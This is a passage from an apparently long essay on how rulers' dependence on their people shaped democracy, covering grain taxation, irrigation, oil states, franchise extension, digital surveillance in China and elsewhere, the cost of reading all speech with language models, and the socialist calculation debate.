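Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that states grew up around cereals because rulers who wanted revenue needed something they could take. Grain ripens at a predictable time and has to be stored, so tax collectors know when to come and where to look. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground for months and rots soon after harvest. Using several datasets covering several thousand years, they compared places by how much more food the soil and climate would yield from cereals than from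 roots and tubers. Societies were more likely to develop a hierarchy where cereals had a greater advantage, but more productive land had no such effect by itself.

In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls land that is very good for roots and tubers a "curse of plenty" because it prevented states from forming and held back economic development. Farmers who wanted to keep their harvest might not have considered this a curse. Rulers everywhere depended on farmers for food, and they emerged where crops were easiest to seize.

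Irrigation gave landowners a similar advantage. *Irrigation and Autocracy* (Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender, 2017) measured the share of each country's farmland on which irrigation could more than double the harvest. That share is 100% in Egypt and zero in Britain. The measure is based on soil and climate, so a country's politics can't have affected it. The paper compared it with how democratic about 160 countries were between 1991 and 2010, on a 21-point scale. Countries whose farming had depended on irrigation scored about six points lower than those that relied on rain, even among countries on the same continent. Allowing for oil production reduced the gap to about five points.

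One argument is that whoever controlled the canals could monopolise the land, which gave landed families the means to resist democracy. In Punjab in the 1920s, for example, districts with more canal irrigation also had more tenant farmers. But people in districts suited to irrigation also think less well of democracy today, and *Ancestral Irrigation and Women's Political Empowerment* (2026) links historical irrigation to women having less political power. Inherited attitudes may therefore explain part of the difference in democracy between irrigated and other areas.

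Some historians reject the idea that irrigation led to authoritarian rule. Blattman, in *Evidence and musings from JG Manning, on ancient Egypt*, quotes Manning's view that controlling irrigation did not cause it in ancient Egypt. Manning was disputing Karl Wittfogel's 1957 claim that large waterworks needed despots to build and run them. States appeared centuries before large waterworks, so Wittfogel was probably wrong about where despotism came from. Bentzen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that canals, once built, made it easier for a few families to keep power.

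A king who cannot work out what his subjects can pay has to ask them. This is the central argument of *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) by David Stasavage, who also worked on the army study. In his account, rule through councils was common across the premodern world wherever rulers had few officials. He and Ali Ahmed had earlier studied a sample of 186 premodern societies and found that councils were more common where harvests varied widely from place to place, which made it harder for a ruler to guess how much he could tax. Chinese emperors built a bureaucracy early and could tax without asking anyone. By Stasavage's estimates, the Song dynasty collected around a tenth of the country's output in the eleventh century, while European kings two centuries later collected about 1%. Those kings had to bargain with assemblies, and when European states eventually built bureaucracies, many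 of the assemblies were strong enough to control the new officials.

Europe and China differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the order of events mattered. But France is a good example within one country. Its kings gradually acquired taxes that they could collect without the consent of the national assembly, the Estates-General. After 1614 they did not call it for 175 years. Louis XVI summoned it in 1789 because he had run out of money, and within weeks it had taken power from him. An AI tax office would put a government in the position of the French kings before 1789, with much better information. Today's democracies already have an assembly before they have such a tax office, which is the right order on Stasavage's account. That doesn't guarantee that the assembly will survive once the government can raise money without it.

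### Being needed and being able to refuse

Landowners have rarely needed workers more than after the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but workers left for employers who would pay more, and serfdom slowly disappeared. Over the following centuries, landowners in much of eastern Europe responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Russia's law code of 1649 abolished the time limit for recovering runaway serfs.

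The economist Evsey Domar explained the eastern pattern in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). If land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand high pay or start their own farms, so landowners have a strong motive to take away their freedom. Whether they succeed depends on whether the government helps them. Plantation owners in the Americas needed workers so badly that they shipped millions of enslaved people across the Atlantic, but gave them no rights.

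Being useful to a ruler gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate, or leave, and bear the consequences. A great many people have already lacked this kind of power, and for them, machines that made refusal pointless would only prolong that.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil states come closest to having a government whose income doesn't depend on its people. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, region, religion and how democratic each had been five years earlier. A country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than a similar country that did not rely on them. Ross suggested that oil income lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

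Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo came to the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data on 168 countries, in some cases going back to 1800, and followed each country before and after it began to rely on oil or minerals. On average, relying on these resources did not make a country less democratic over the long run, and sometimes seemed to make it more democratic.

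The two methods can give different answers for the same country. If an oil state scores 2 out of 10 for democracy and a neighbour without oil scores 8, comparing the two suggests that oil lowers the score by six points. If the oil state already scored 2 before anyone found oil there, comparing it with its own past suggests that oil had no effect. Haber and Menaldo raised this objection to earlier work, and it is fair, because many oil states were poor autocracies to begin with. But if the neighbour also started at 2 and became democratic later, oil might have stopped the first country from doing the same, and comparing that country only with its own past would miss this. Haber and Menaldo tried to address the problem by comparing each oil state with the countries in its region that had little oil, and still found no oil curse.

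Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the whole period together obscures a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poor countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and Haber and Menaldo's own data show that from about 1980 oil made a move to democracy less likely. This is a plausible reconciliation, since a government still depends on taxpayers when the oil money goes to a foreign company. It also means the case for an oil curse rests on a few decades and largely on the Middle East.

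Norway found oil in 1969 and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had a strong parliament, honest courts and a varied economy before the oil money arrived. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power much more than it helps anyone overthrow an established democracy.

The Gulf states don't easily fit the idea that rulers share power when they need people. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they have few rights and the government can deport them. Citizens, whose labour the economy could mostly do without, get secure jobs, free health care and housing help, but have very little say in how the country is run. The rulers appear to be paying for loyalty from the people who could most easily challenge them, and a ruler made rich by AI who still feared his citizens might do the same.

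### The vote as a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why the rich would give poor people the vote when they could offer them money. They argue that a promise of money isn't credible, because the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally and the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. The vote lets poor people decide how much the rich will pay in later years.

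Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose redistribution is worth 10 a year to the poor, and a revolution would give them only 6 a year because of the damage it does. They value each year at 90% of the one before, so the revolution is worth 60 in total. The rich are frightened now and will pay 10, but in any later year there is only a chance q that they will be frightened enough to pay again. Their promise is worth

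10 + 10q × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 + 90q.

If the poor have a 20% chance of being able to threaten a revolt in any given year, the promise is worth 28 to them, and they would rather have a revolution. The vote is worth 100 because it brings redistribution every year, so the rich grant it. If the chance is above 56%, the promise is worth more than a revolution, and the rich can keep power to themselves. Oddly, people who can threaten a revolt only occasionally get the vote, while people who can threaten one constantly get welfare payments. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this helped explain why imperial Germany, with its powerful socialist movement, had social insurance long before full democracy.

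If machines made revolution hopeless, the rich would not have to offer the poor anything. The model also assumes that the rich can't take back the vote once the threat of revolution has passed, but a government with an obedient automated army might be able to.

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the theory on Britain's Reform Act of 1832 in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Most of the riots fell between two general elections, the second of which was largely about reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that reformers won a larger share of the seats where there had been more rioting nearby. The riots started in Kent and spread from village to village, so a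 constituency's exposure depended partly on its location and not only on its voters' opinions.

This is good evidence that frightened voters will share power, but the rioters gained nothing from the Act. After it passed, only about 18% of adult men in England and Wales could vote. Most of them owned or rented reasonably valuable property, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. The Act looks more like an attempt to win over the middle classes before they sided with the poor than a bargain with the rioters.

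Members of Parliament also had other motives. In March 1831 the first version of the bill passed a crucial vote by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck studied that vote in a later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019). They found that peaceful campaigning had an important influence, and that some members supported the bill because their own counties would gain seats. Riots in towns had some effect, but Aidt and Franck detected no effect from riots in the countryside. Because the bill passed by one vote, each of these influences could have been decisive.

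### Rights that need does not explain

Women's suffrage does not fit well with the idea that rulers share power when they need people. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after nearly 32,000 of them had signed a petition. The government wasn't conscripting women, and nobody expected them to revolt. French women kept the factories running during the First World War, yet the Senate blocked women's suffrage in 1922 and they could not vote until 1944. Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians supported votes for women when elections were close and they expected to gain from the new voters, provided that women had organised a large movement to demand it.

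Rivalry among politicians can also lead them to extend rights to men. In 1866 the Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal bill to extend the vote in Britain, and the next year they passed a more generous one. Fear may have played a part, since there were riots in Hyde Park between the two bills, but a party seeking an advantage over its opponents could have reason to extend the vote even without fear.

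Ideas and law have protected people with even less to bargain with. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, after decades of campaigning by people who mostly had nothing to gain from abolition, although a large revolt in Jamaica had also made slavery look dangerous to keep. In 1995 South Africa's new Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty for murder, even though most of the public supported the penalty. The government didn't depend on convicted murderers, but they were protected because judges thought the constitution covered them and officials obeyed the judges.

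Someone who accepts the premise can reply, as with pensioners' votes, that all these reforms happened in states that still needed a great many people, and that those people's cooperation kept elections and courts in force. Nobody can rule that out, but it differs from the original claim. In this version, people's cooperation is a background condition for rights, while ideas, law and party competition explain who gets them and when.

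This weaker premise is still cause for concern. Rulers have often become less willing to share power after gaining money or weapons that their own people couldn't withhold, as France's kings did and many oil states probably have since the 1970s. Where people had already won a strong parliament and independent courts, they usually kept them, even after governments stopped needing mass armies. AI that obeyed its owners would therefore threaten people in autocracies soonest, by making them less likely ever to win such institutions. Citizens of democracies would have more protection, as long as the people or machines that carry out a president's orders would also enforce a court's ruling against him.

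## What digital surveillance and censorship have done for governments so far

Autocracies have used computers to watch and censor people for more than twenty years, so there is some evidence about how much this helps rulers. The best evidence comes from China, and nearly all of it predates capable language models. Researchers have mostly counted arrests and protests, which happen often. Regimes fall much less often, so it is harder to tell whether surveillance keeps them in power.

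### What the Stasi achieved without computers

The Stasi's enormous network of employees and informers could not save East Germany's communist government. On 9 October 1989, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew the march was coming, and thousands of police and soldiers were waiting in the city, but nobody ordered them to attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Soviet Union had decided not to send troops to save the regime, and more informers would not have changed that decision.

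The Stasi's informers did lasting harm to East German society. The Stasi recruited more heavily in some districts than in others, so neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have quite different numbers of informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared otherwise similar counties across these borders and found that, after reunification, people in the more heavily watched ones trusted one another and public institutions less. A 2016 version of the study also found that these counties had fewer self-employed people and more unemployment, and that more people moved away during the 1990s and 2000s.

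This harm eventually reduces the revenue of a ruler who lives on taxes. Cameras and databases may do less damage, because much of the harm probably came from people knowing or fearing that a friend was an informer. Nobody can check this yet, since mass digital surveillance hasn't existed long enough for anyone to measure its effects over decades.

### Databases, cameras and arrests in China

In 1998, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a national digital surveillance system. The first phase linked local population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to software that searched websites for sensitive words. If someone on the police watch list books a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerts the police in his home district, who send officers to stop him.

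*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) uses budgets from 1994 to 2007 to compare counties whose police had completed the first phase of the surveillance system by 2005 with those that had not. Security spending rose by 11.6% more in the first group. Counties that already repressed more people might have built the system sooner, and a second method that allows for this gives an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits on the effect.

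The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The pilot counties then detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties. That nearly doubled the average of 0.13, but it amounts to about one extra detention per county every ten years. The prisoner records are incomplete, though the result holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, are excluded. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras.

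Counties with the system also spent less on welfare and other public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its most determined opponents has to keep everyone else content enough not to join them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a county has 100 people who might organise a protest. Clinics and pensions that would keep their neighbours from joining cost $2 million a year, and watching or detaining one suspect costs $5,000. If the police can only narrow the organisers down to 1,000 suspects, repression costs $5 million, so the county pays for the clinics and pensions. If a better database cuts the list to 200, repression costs $1 million, and the county can stop paying for them, even though most of the people who lose them were never suspects. Similarly, the ruler in the selectorate example stopped building waterworks once it became cheaper to pay his supporters in cash.

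Police forces in China later adopted facial recognition, and they bought more of it in the three months after local unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found this by matching 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. One contract, signed in 2018 by a city's police in Heilongjiang, required a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

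Because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used thunder, rain and visibility, which affect whether people protest on a given day but are not affected by police purchases. If facial recognition works, weather that favours protest should lead to fewer protests in places where the police already have more of it than in places where they have less.

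They found that where the police's stock of this AI was one standard deviation larger (a measure of how much places typically differ), favourable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police also had more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

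The evidence is good but not conclusive. The estimate for facial recognition alone is borderline significant in some versions of the analysis, and the contracts show what the police bought but not how they used it. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied the technology. Within two years of winning a police contract that followed unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half, some of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. The demand for control seems to have helped Chinese companies in this industry keep up with the rest of the world, whereas Caplan expected closed totalitarian regimes to fall behind. However, most of the new products were modest improvements,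 and China traded freely with other countries throughout.

A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the first measured evidence of AI replacing people who carry out a ruler's coercion. It can be consistent with Xu's finding that security spending rose, because the early databases may have given the police more people to pursue, while facial recognition may later have done some of the work of patrol officers.

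### The people who still do the watching

Minxin Pei, a political scientist, thinks outsiders overestimate the role of technology in China's surveillance. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argues that the system depends mainly on people and on the Communist Party's presence in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods. He estimates that informers make up roughly 1% of the population. Police officers and local officials also keep files on people they consider risky and visit them before sensitive dates. The party built most of this organisation before it had facial recognition, and Pei doubts that a dictatorship without such a party could get the same results by buying the same technology.

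Pei also explains how the party avoids depending on one powerful secret police force like the Stasi. It divides surveillance among the political police, ordinary police stations, employers and neighbourhood committees, so no single agency knows enough to threaten the leadership. This protection requires a very large number of people to take part.

*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, a chapter by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes digital technology and these grassroots organisations working together, which makes it hard to say how much either contributes. The party survived 1989 without facial recognition, so Pei is probably right about what has kept it in power for most of its history. Beraja and colleagues measured only the effect of adding AI to an existing organisation.

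The protests of November 2022 tested both China's surveillance technology and the organisation behind it. After a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, many Chinese blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims, and crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, some holding blank sheets of paper. Police used phone data and cameras to find people who had taken part, but the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within two weeks. As PRIO observes, China's population is the most digitally surveilled in the world and still protests, although there might have been more protests without the surveillance.

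Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more carefully, partly because they monitor their own behavior and one another's. The effect fades as people get used to the cameras and lower their estimate of the risk. A government could restore the fear by punishing more people, but the punishments would cost money and cause resentment.

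A government may prefer that people don't think about what its cameras are for. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey with 50 interviews in ten Chinese localities, found that people viewed digital control more negatively when they were aware of its repressive side. But hiding surveillance to avoid resentment also reduces its deterrent effect.

### Censorship and chatbots

Censorship can work even when people have a way around it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang offered university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment lasted 18 months and involved about 1,800 students. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

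Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read foreign news by rewarding correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned about events the government had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. They told their roommates some of what they had learned, but too little for the news to spread far. Beijing's students are unusual, and many hope for good careers within the system, so other people might have been more curious. Even so, the experiment suggests that a censor doesn't have to make information impossible to find if few people look for it.

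Chatbots could make people even less likely to look for censored information, because someone who gets a fluent answer has little reason to search further. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to test their models on questions the models should refuse, and to reach a refusal rate of at least 95%. Jennifer Pan and Xu found in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026) that Chinese models refused more questions about China's politics than foreign models did, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. Nobody has yet repeated Chen and Yang's experiment with chatbots to measure how this changes people's opinions.

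Governments also appear to want language models to do the monitoring. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) describes 133,000 examples of sensitive writing from a system that used a language model to flag posts. The topics included rural poverty, corrupt police, military movements and Taiwan. A language model can recognise a complaint or an old fable about losing power even if it contains no banned words. The leaked files didn't show who had built the system or whether anyone had put it to use.

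OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. The Golden Shield already did something similar with petitioners' train tickets. These cases show what some officials want, but they don't show whether language models reduce protest more than older software did.

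### When phones and social media help protesters

Studies of phones and social media have found effects in the opposite direction. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei's *Liberation Technology* (2020) covers Africa from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies might have built masts first in towns that were already restless, so Manacorda and Tesei used differences in lightning frequency to isolate the effect of coverage. Lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage. They found that phones made protests more common during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by missing work, but made little difference in good times.

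In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Many of its first users had studied with its founder, Pavel Durov, at university in Saint Petersburg, and they invited friends from home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in those years therefore had more users later. During the protests over the fraudulent election of December 2011, a city with 10% more users was 4.6% more likely to have a protest, and 19% more people took part.

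The network seems to have helped people organise rather than turned them against the government, since support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more users. This fits Kuran's account of how protests grow. But Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later, and Durov lost control of the company to businessmen close to the Kremlin in 2014.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared the spread of fast mobile internet with survey answers from about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as 3G arrived, but only where the internet was uncensored. It fell more where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet, probably because people there learned more from their phones. The results suggest that a government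 can have a modern phone network without losing support if it controls what people read on it.

These findings are compatible with the ones from China. When phones and social media first spread, many autocrats had little control over them, and protests organised partly online helped bring down four long-serving Arab rulers in 2011 and 2012. Other governments then learned to block, monitor and flood the same networks. AI could follow the same pattern, with citizens gaining first and governments catching up, but governments started buying surveillance AI before most citizens had AI of their own.

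### The same features in democracies

Laws and courts are supposed to stop elected governments from using such systems the way autocrats do. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, following each from the original idea to its present use. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies had several of the same features that help a government control people, including large linked databases, exemptions for the police and rules that users ignore. They had expected these features to vary with the type of regime.

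Moscow's metro introduced Sfera as a way to pay by face. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests, sometimes ahead of public holidays, before any protest had happened. In the United States, police officers have to give a reason when they search the records of Flock Safety, a private company with licence-plate cameras in thousands of cities, but many officers give reasons too vague to audit. Israel's army said that analysts verified the people its Lavender system recommended as targets in Gaza, but investigative reporters found that some analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was male.

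Even a simple surveillance system can be dangerous. In Xinjiang, a police platform collects data on the Uyghurs from cameras and phone checks, then flags people for detention using simple rules rather than AI predictions.

Systems with similar features can have different results. Sania and colleagues studied what enables authoritarian practices and left what restrains them for later work. They also covered only six systems, chosen partly because information about them was available in English. Officials formally scrapped only one, Amsterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud, after tests found that it was biased and performed worse than the existing method. The city had disclosed the test results, and people could criticise the project without risking prison. Moscow's system is still expanding. Courts, journalists and elections may therefore help to stop a government from keeping such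 a system, even if they do little to stop it from building one.

### The cost of reading everything

The Stasi could read only a small part of what East Germans said and wrote. A rough calculation shows how much language models have changed this. In 2007, Matthias Mehl and colleagues found that students in the United States and Mexico who wore recorders spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, 100 million people speak 1.6 trillion words a day. That is roughly 2.1 trillion tokens, the units in which language models process text, because four tokens cover about three English words.

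In 2025 Google charged $0.10 to read a million tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The daily bill would be

2.13 million × $0.10 = $213,000,

or about 78 cents per person per year. Even if each person's file gained a 50-token summary every day, this would add only about 1% to the bill. The table compares reading with other costs, assuming that people speak 150 words a minute and that a security officer costs $20,000 a year.

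| Task, for 100 million people | Price or number of staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything with a small model | $0.10 per million tokens | $78 million |
| Read everything with a stronger model | $3 per million tokens, the 2025 price of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2.3 billion |
| Turn all the speech into text | $0.003 a minute, OpenAI's 2025 estimate for its cheaper transcription model | $12 billion |
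| Employ as many staff per inhabitant as the Stasi | 562,500 people, not counting 1.2 million informers | $11 billion |

Even at ten times the price, reading with the small model would cost much less than the staff. The model would replace only part of the staff's work, since they did far more than read, but it would read everything, which they never could.

Collecting the words is more expensive than reading them. At these prices, transcription costs about 150 times as much as reading with the small model, although a government that ran its own transcription software would pay much less. It would also need a microphone near every speaker, and people who knew their phones were recording could leave them at home. Messages are already text, but the government would have to get them from the companies that carry them, or break into people's phones if the messages were encrypted. China has largely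 solved this problem because its main messaging companies have to cooperate with the police. Many other governments can't make foreign companies cooperate.

Acting on the results takes even more people. If the model flagged one person in a thousand each day and an officer needed a day to investigate each, the government would need 100,000 officers every day. A second model could shorten the list, but people would still have to visit suspects and guard prisons. Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year while China was building its surveillance system there, according to a count by the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. The detentions also required camps, guards and officials willing to run them.

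A government can save money by punishing only a few people and relying on fear to deter the rest. This works if everyone believes the police could come for them, so the government still needs enough police to make the threat credible. Digital surveillance makes each officer more useful by cutting the time he wastes searching, but it doesn't yet let a ruler manage without officers.

### Fewer protests and longer rule

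Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, tested whether digital control helps dictatorships in general. They combined six ratings by country experts into an index of how much each government censored, monitored or shut down the internet and social media. For dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, they compared each regime's score with the protests it faced the following year. More digital repression lowered the risk of protest. Governments that relied more on digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment, so they were adding it to older methods, much as Xu found in China.

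In Cambodia, thousands of people demonstrated after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government used force against them, temporarily blocked Facebook, created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and gave itself more power over telecommunications companies. Protests against the government fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Since the government used both violence and digital control, it's impossible to tell from this case alone which mattered more.

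The link between digital repression and how long regimes lasted was weaker. Regimes that used more of it lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few regimes fall in any year, so 17 years of data could miss a real effect. The difference could also be chance, or durable regimes might have more time and money to build digital repression systems.

Digital surveillance and censorship can have a large effect on protest but a much smaller one on whether a regime survives, because protests cause only some regime collapses. From 1946 to 2000, coups removed about a third of the regimes that fell, and protests removed 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups removed 9% and protests 23%. Elections removed about as many as protests did, and many of those elections took place during mass protests.

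If digital control prevented every collapse caused directly by protest, the typical autocracy's annual risk of losing power would fall from 4.8% to 3.7%, and its chance of lasting a century would rise from 0.7% to about 2%. If it also prevented every election defeat, the annual risk would fall to 2.6% and the chance of lasting a century would rise to about 7%. This would help a dictator who hopes to rule for thirty years, but coups, wars and his own succession would still threaten permanent rule.

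Digital tools might also help a ruler prevent coups, since he can use them to watch his generals as well as his citizens. Researchers have found that China's censors often leave posts about local corruption online, which helps the leadership monitor its own officials. The index that Frantz and colleagues used covers only the internet and social media, so it can't measure how closely a ruler watches the people around him.

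## Whether one central intelligence could replace dispersed knowledge

A government that could read everything its people wrote would still have to decide how much steel to make, which factories should get it and what to do when a mine floods. In the "socialist calculation debate" of the 1920s to the 1940s, economists argued over whether any central authority could make such decisions well. The debate was about state ownership of industry, but it is also the classic debate about central decision-making, because the critics claimed that even honest and clever planners would fail.

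### Prices, planners and a shortage of tin

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people in a socialist state could trade consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes, and so show what they valued. But if the state owned every mine and turbine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Suppose the state needs electricity and can either dam a river or extend a coal mine. Engineers can list the tonnes of concrete and hours of labour each option would take. Without prices, they can't total each list in a common unit, so they can't tell which option leaves more for everything else.

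Mises conceded that state enterprises inside a market economy managed well enough, because they could use market prices and copy private firms. In a later passage on Econlib, he asked what use a director in 1949 could make of the prices of 1900. A socialist country can use current foreign prices, but a world government would have none.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 with what Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* calls "market socialism". The state would own the major industries, and a central planning board would set prices. Managers would have to take those prices as given, produce at the lowest cost and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Lange proposes that the board start with random prices and correct them by trial and error. For example, if factories ordered 12 million tonnes of steel and the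 mills offered only 10 million, the board would raise the price until orders matched supply, without needing to know how anyone made steel.

Lange thanked Mises for raising the problem and suggested putting up a statue of him at the planning board. According to Jesús Huerta de Soto's *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), Mises thought the socialists had surrendered, since they now wanted to bring back the competition they had promised to abolish.

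Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. An economy runs largely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and it can't reach a central planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location.

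His example was a shortage of tin. Suppose that five manufacturers each use 20 tonnes a year at $20,000 a tonne (these figures are invented).

| Product | Most the maker would pay for a tonne before switching to something else |
|---|---|
| Solder | $60,000 |
| Food cans | $40,000 |
| Bearings | $35,000 |
| Pewter mugs | $25,000 |
| Toy soldiers | $22,000 |

Suppose a mine closes and the supply of tin drops from 100 tonnes to 60. The price rises past $25,000 a tonne, the makers of mugs and toys switch to other metals, and the other three manufacturers keep using tin. The economy gives up uses of tin worth 20 × ($25,000 + $22,000) = $940,000. A planner who didn't know the figures in the table might try to be fair by cutting everyone's allowance by 40%, but that would give up uses worth $1,456,000. The planner could ask the manufacturers how badly they need tin, but each has a reason to call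 it irreplaceable. In a market, a manufacturer has to back that claim by paying the higher price. The toy maker can also respond to the higher price without knowing that a mine closed.

Lange's board could also raise the price of tin. Hayek answered that economic problems arise only because things change. A board would have to notice each shortage and revise its prices for every grade and place, while a buyer and a seller can agree on a new price the same afternoon. Hayek had also asked in 1940 what would make Lange's managers follow their instructions. He thought the state would need a great many controllers to check the managers' calculations, as Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to Mises's essay.

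These arguments contain four separate obstacles: computing a plan, collecting the facts, obtaining knowledge that people cannot or will not state, and agreeing on aims. AI helps much more with some than with others.

### Computing the plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined the computing problem in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He started from linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped invent. The planner gives each product a weight, lists the resources and the ways of turning them into products, and looks for the quantities with the highest weighted total. For n quantities, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi could cite was a number of steps proportional to

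(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of quantities, the computation needed grows as n^3.5, so a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. The table shows how the solving time increases with the number of places. The last column uses a faster method that Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published in 2019, whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37.

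| Places | Quantities to plan | Time if work grows like n^3.5 | Time if work grows like n^2.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 second | 1 second |
| 10 | 120 million | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 1.2 billion | 116 days | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 1,000 years | 5 months |

The newer method is a theoretical result, not software that planners could install, and assuming it starts at one second makes it look faster than it would be in practice. Still, it shows that Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years depended on the mathematics of the time as well as on the size of the Soviet economy.

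Accepting a rougher plan saves little computing time, because the time depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of 1% instead of 0.1% saves a third of the time. As far as anyone knows, calculating only the prices, as Lange's followers might prefer, is as hard as calculating the whole plan. Fixed costs make planning harder still. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a plane however few passengers it carries, and no general method handles choices of that kind quickly.

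Shalizi also considered splitting the plan among many computers, each ignoring most of what the others were doing. That would be fast, but the computers would have to trade with one another to correct their mismatches, and each would be very much like a firm in a market.

A planner could settle for a workable plan instead of the best one. The socialist writers Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell have long argued that such a plan is much easier to compute than the general formula suggests, because each industry uses only some of the economy's products. Shoe factories, for example, use leather and glue but no jet engines. A workable plan may be far from the best one, but no real market reaches the best one either. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi agreed that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle", and that planners will be able to handle a wider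 range of problems as computing power grows. A ruler with enormous computers has less reason to fear this obstacle than the other three.

### Collecting the facts

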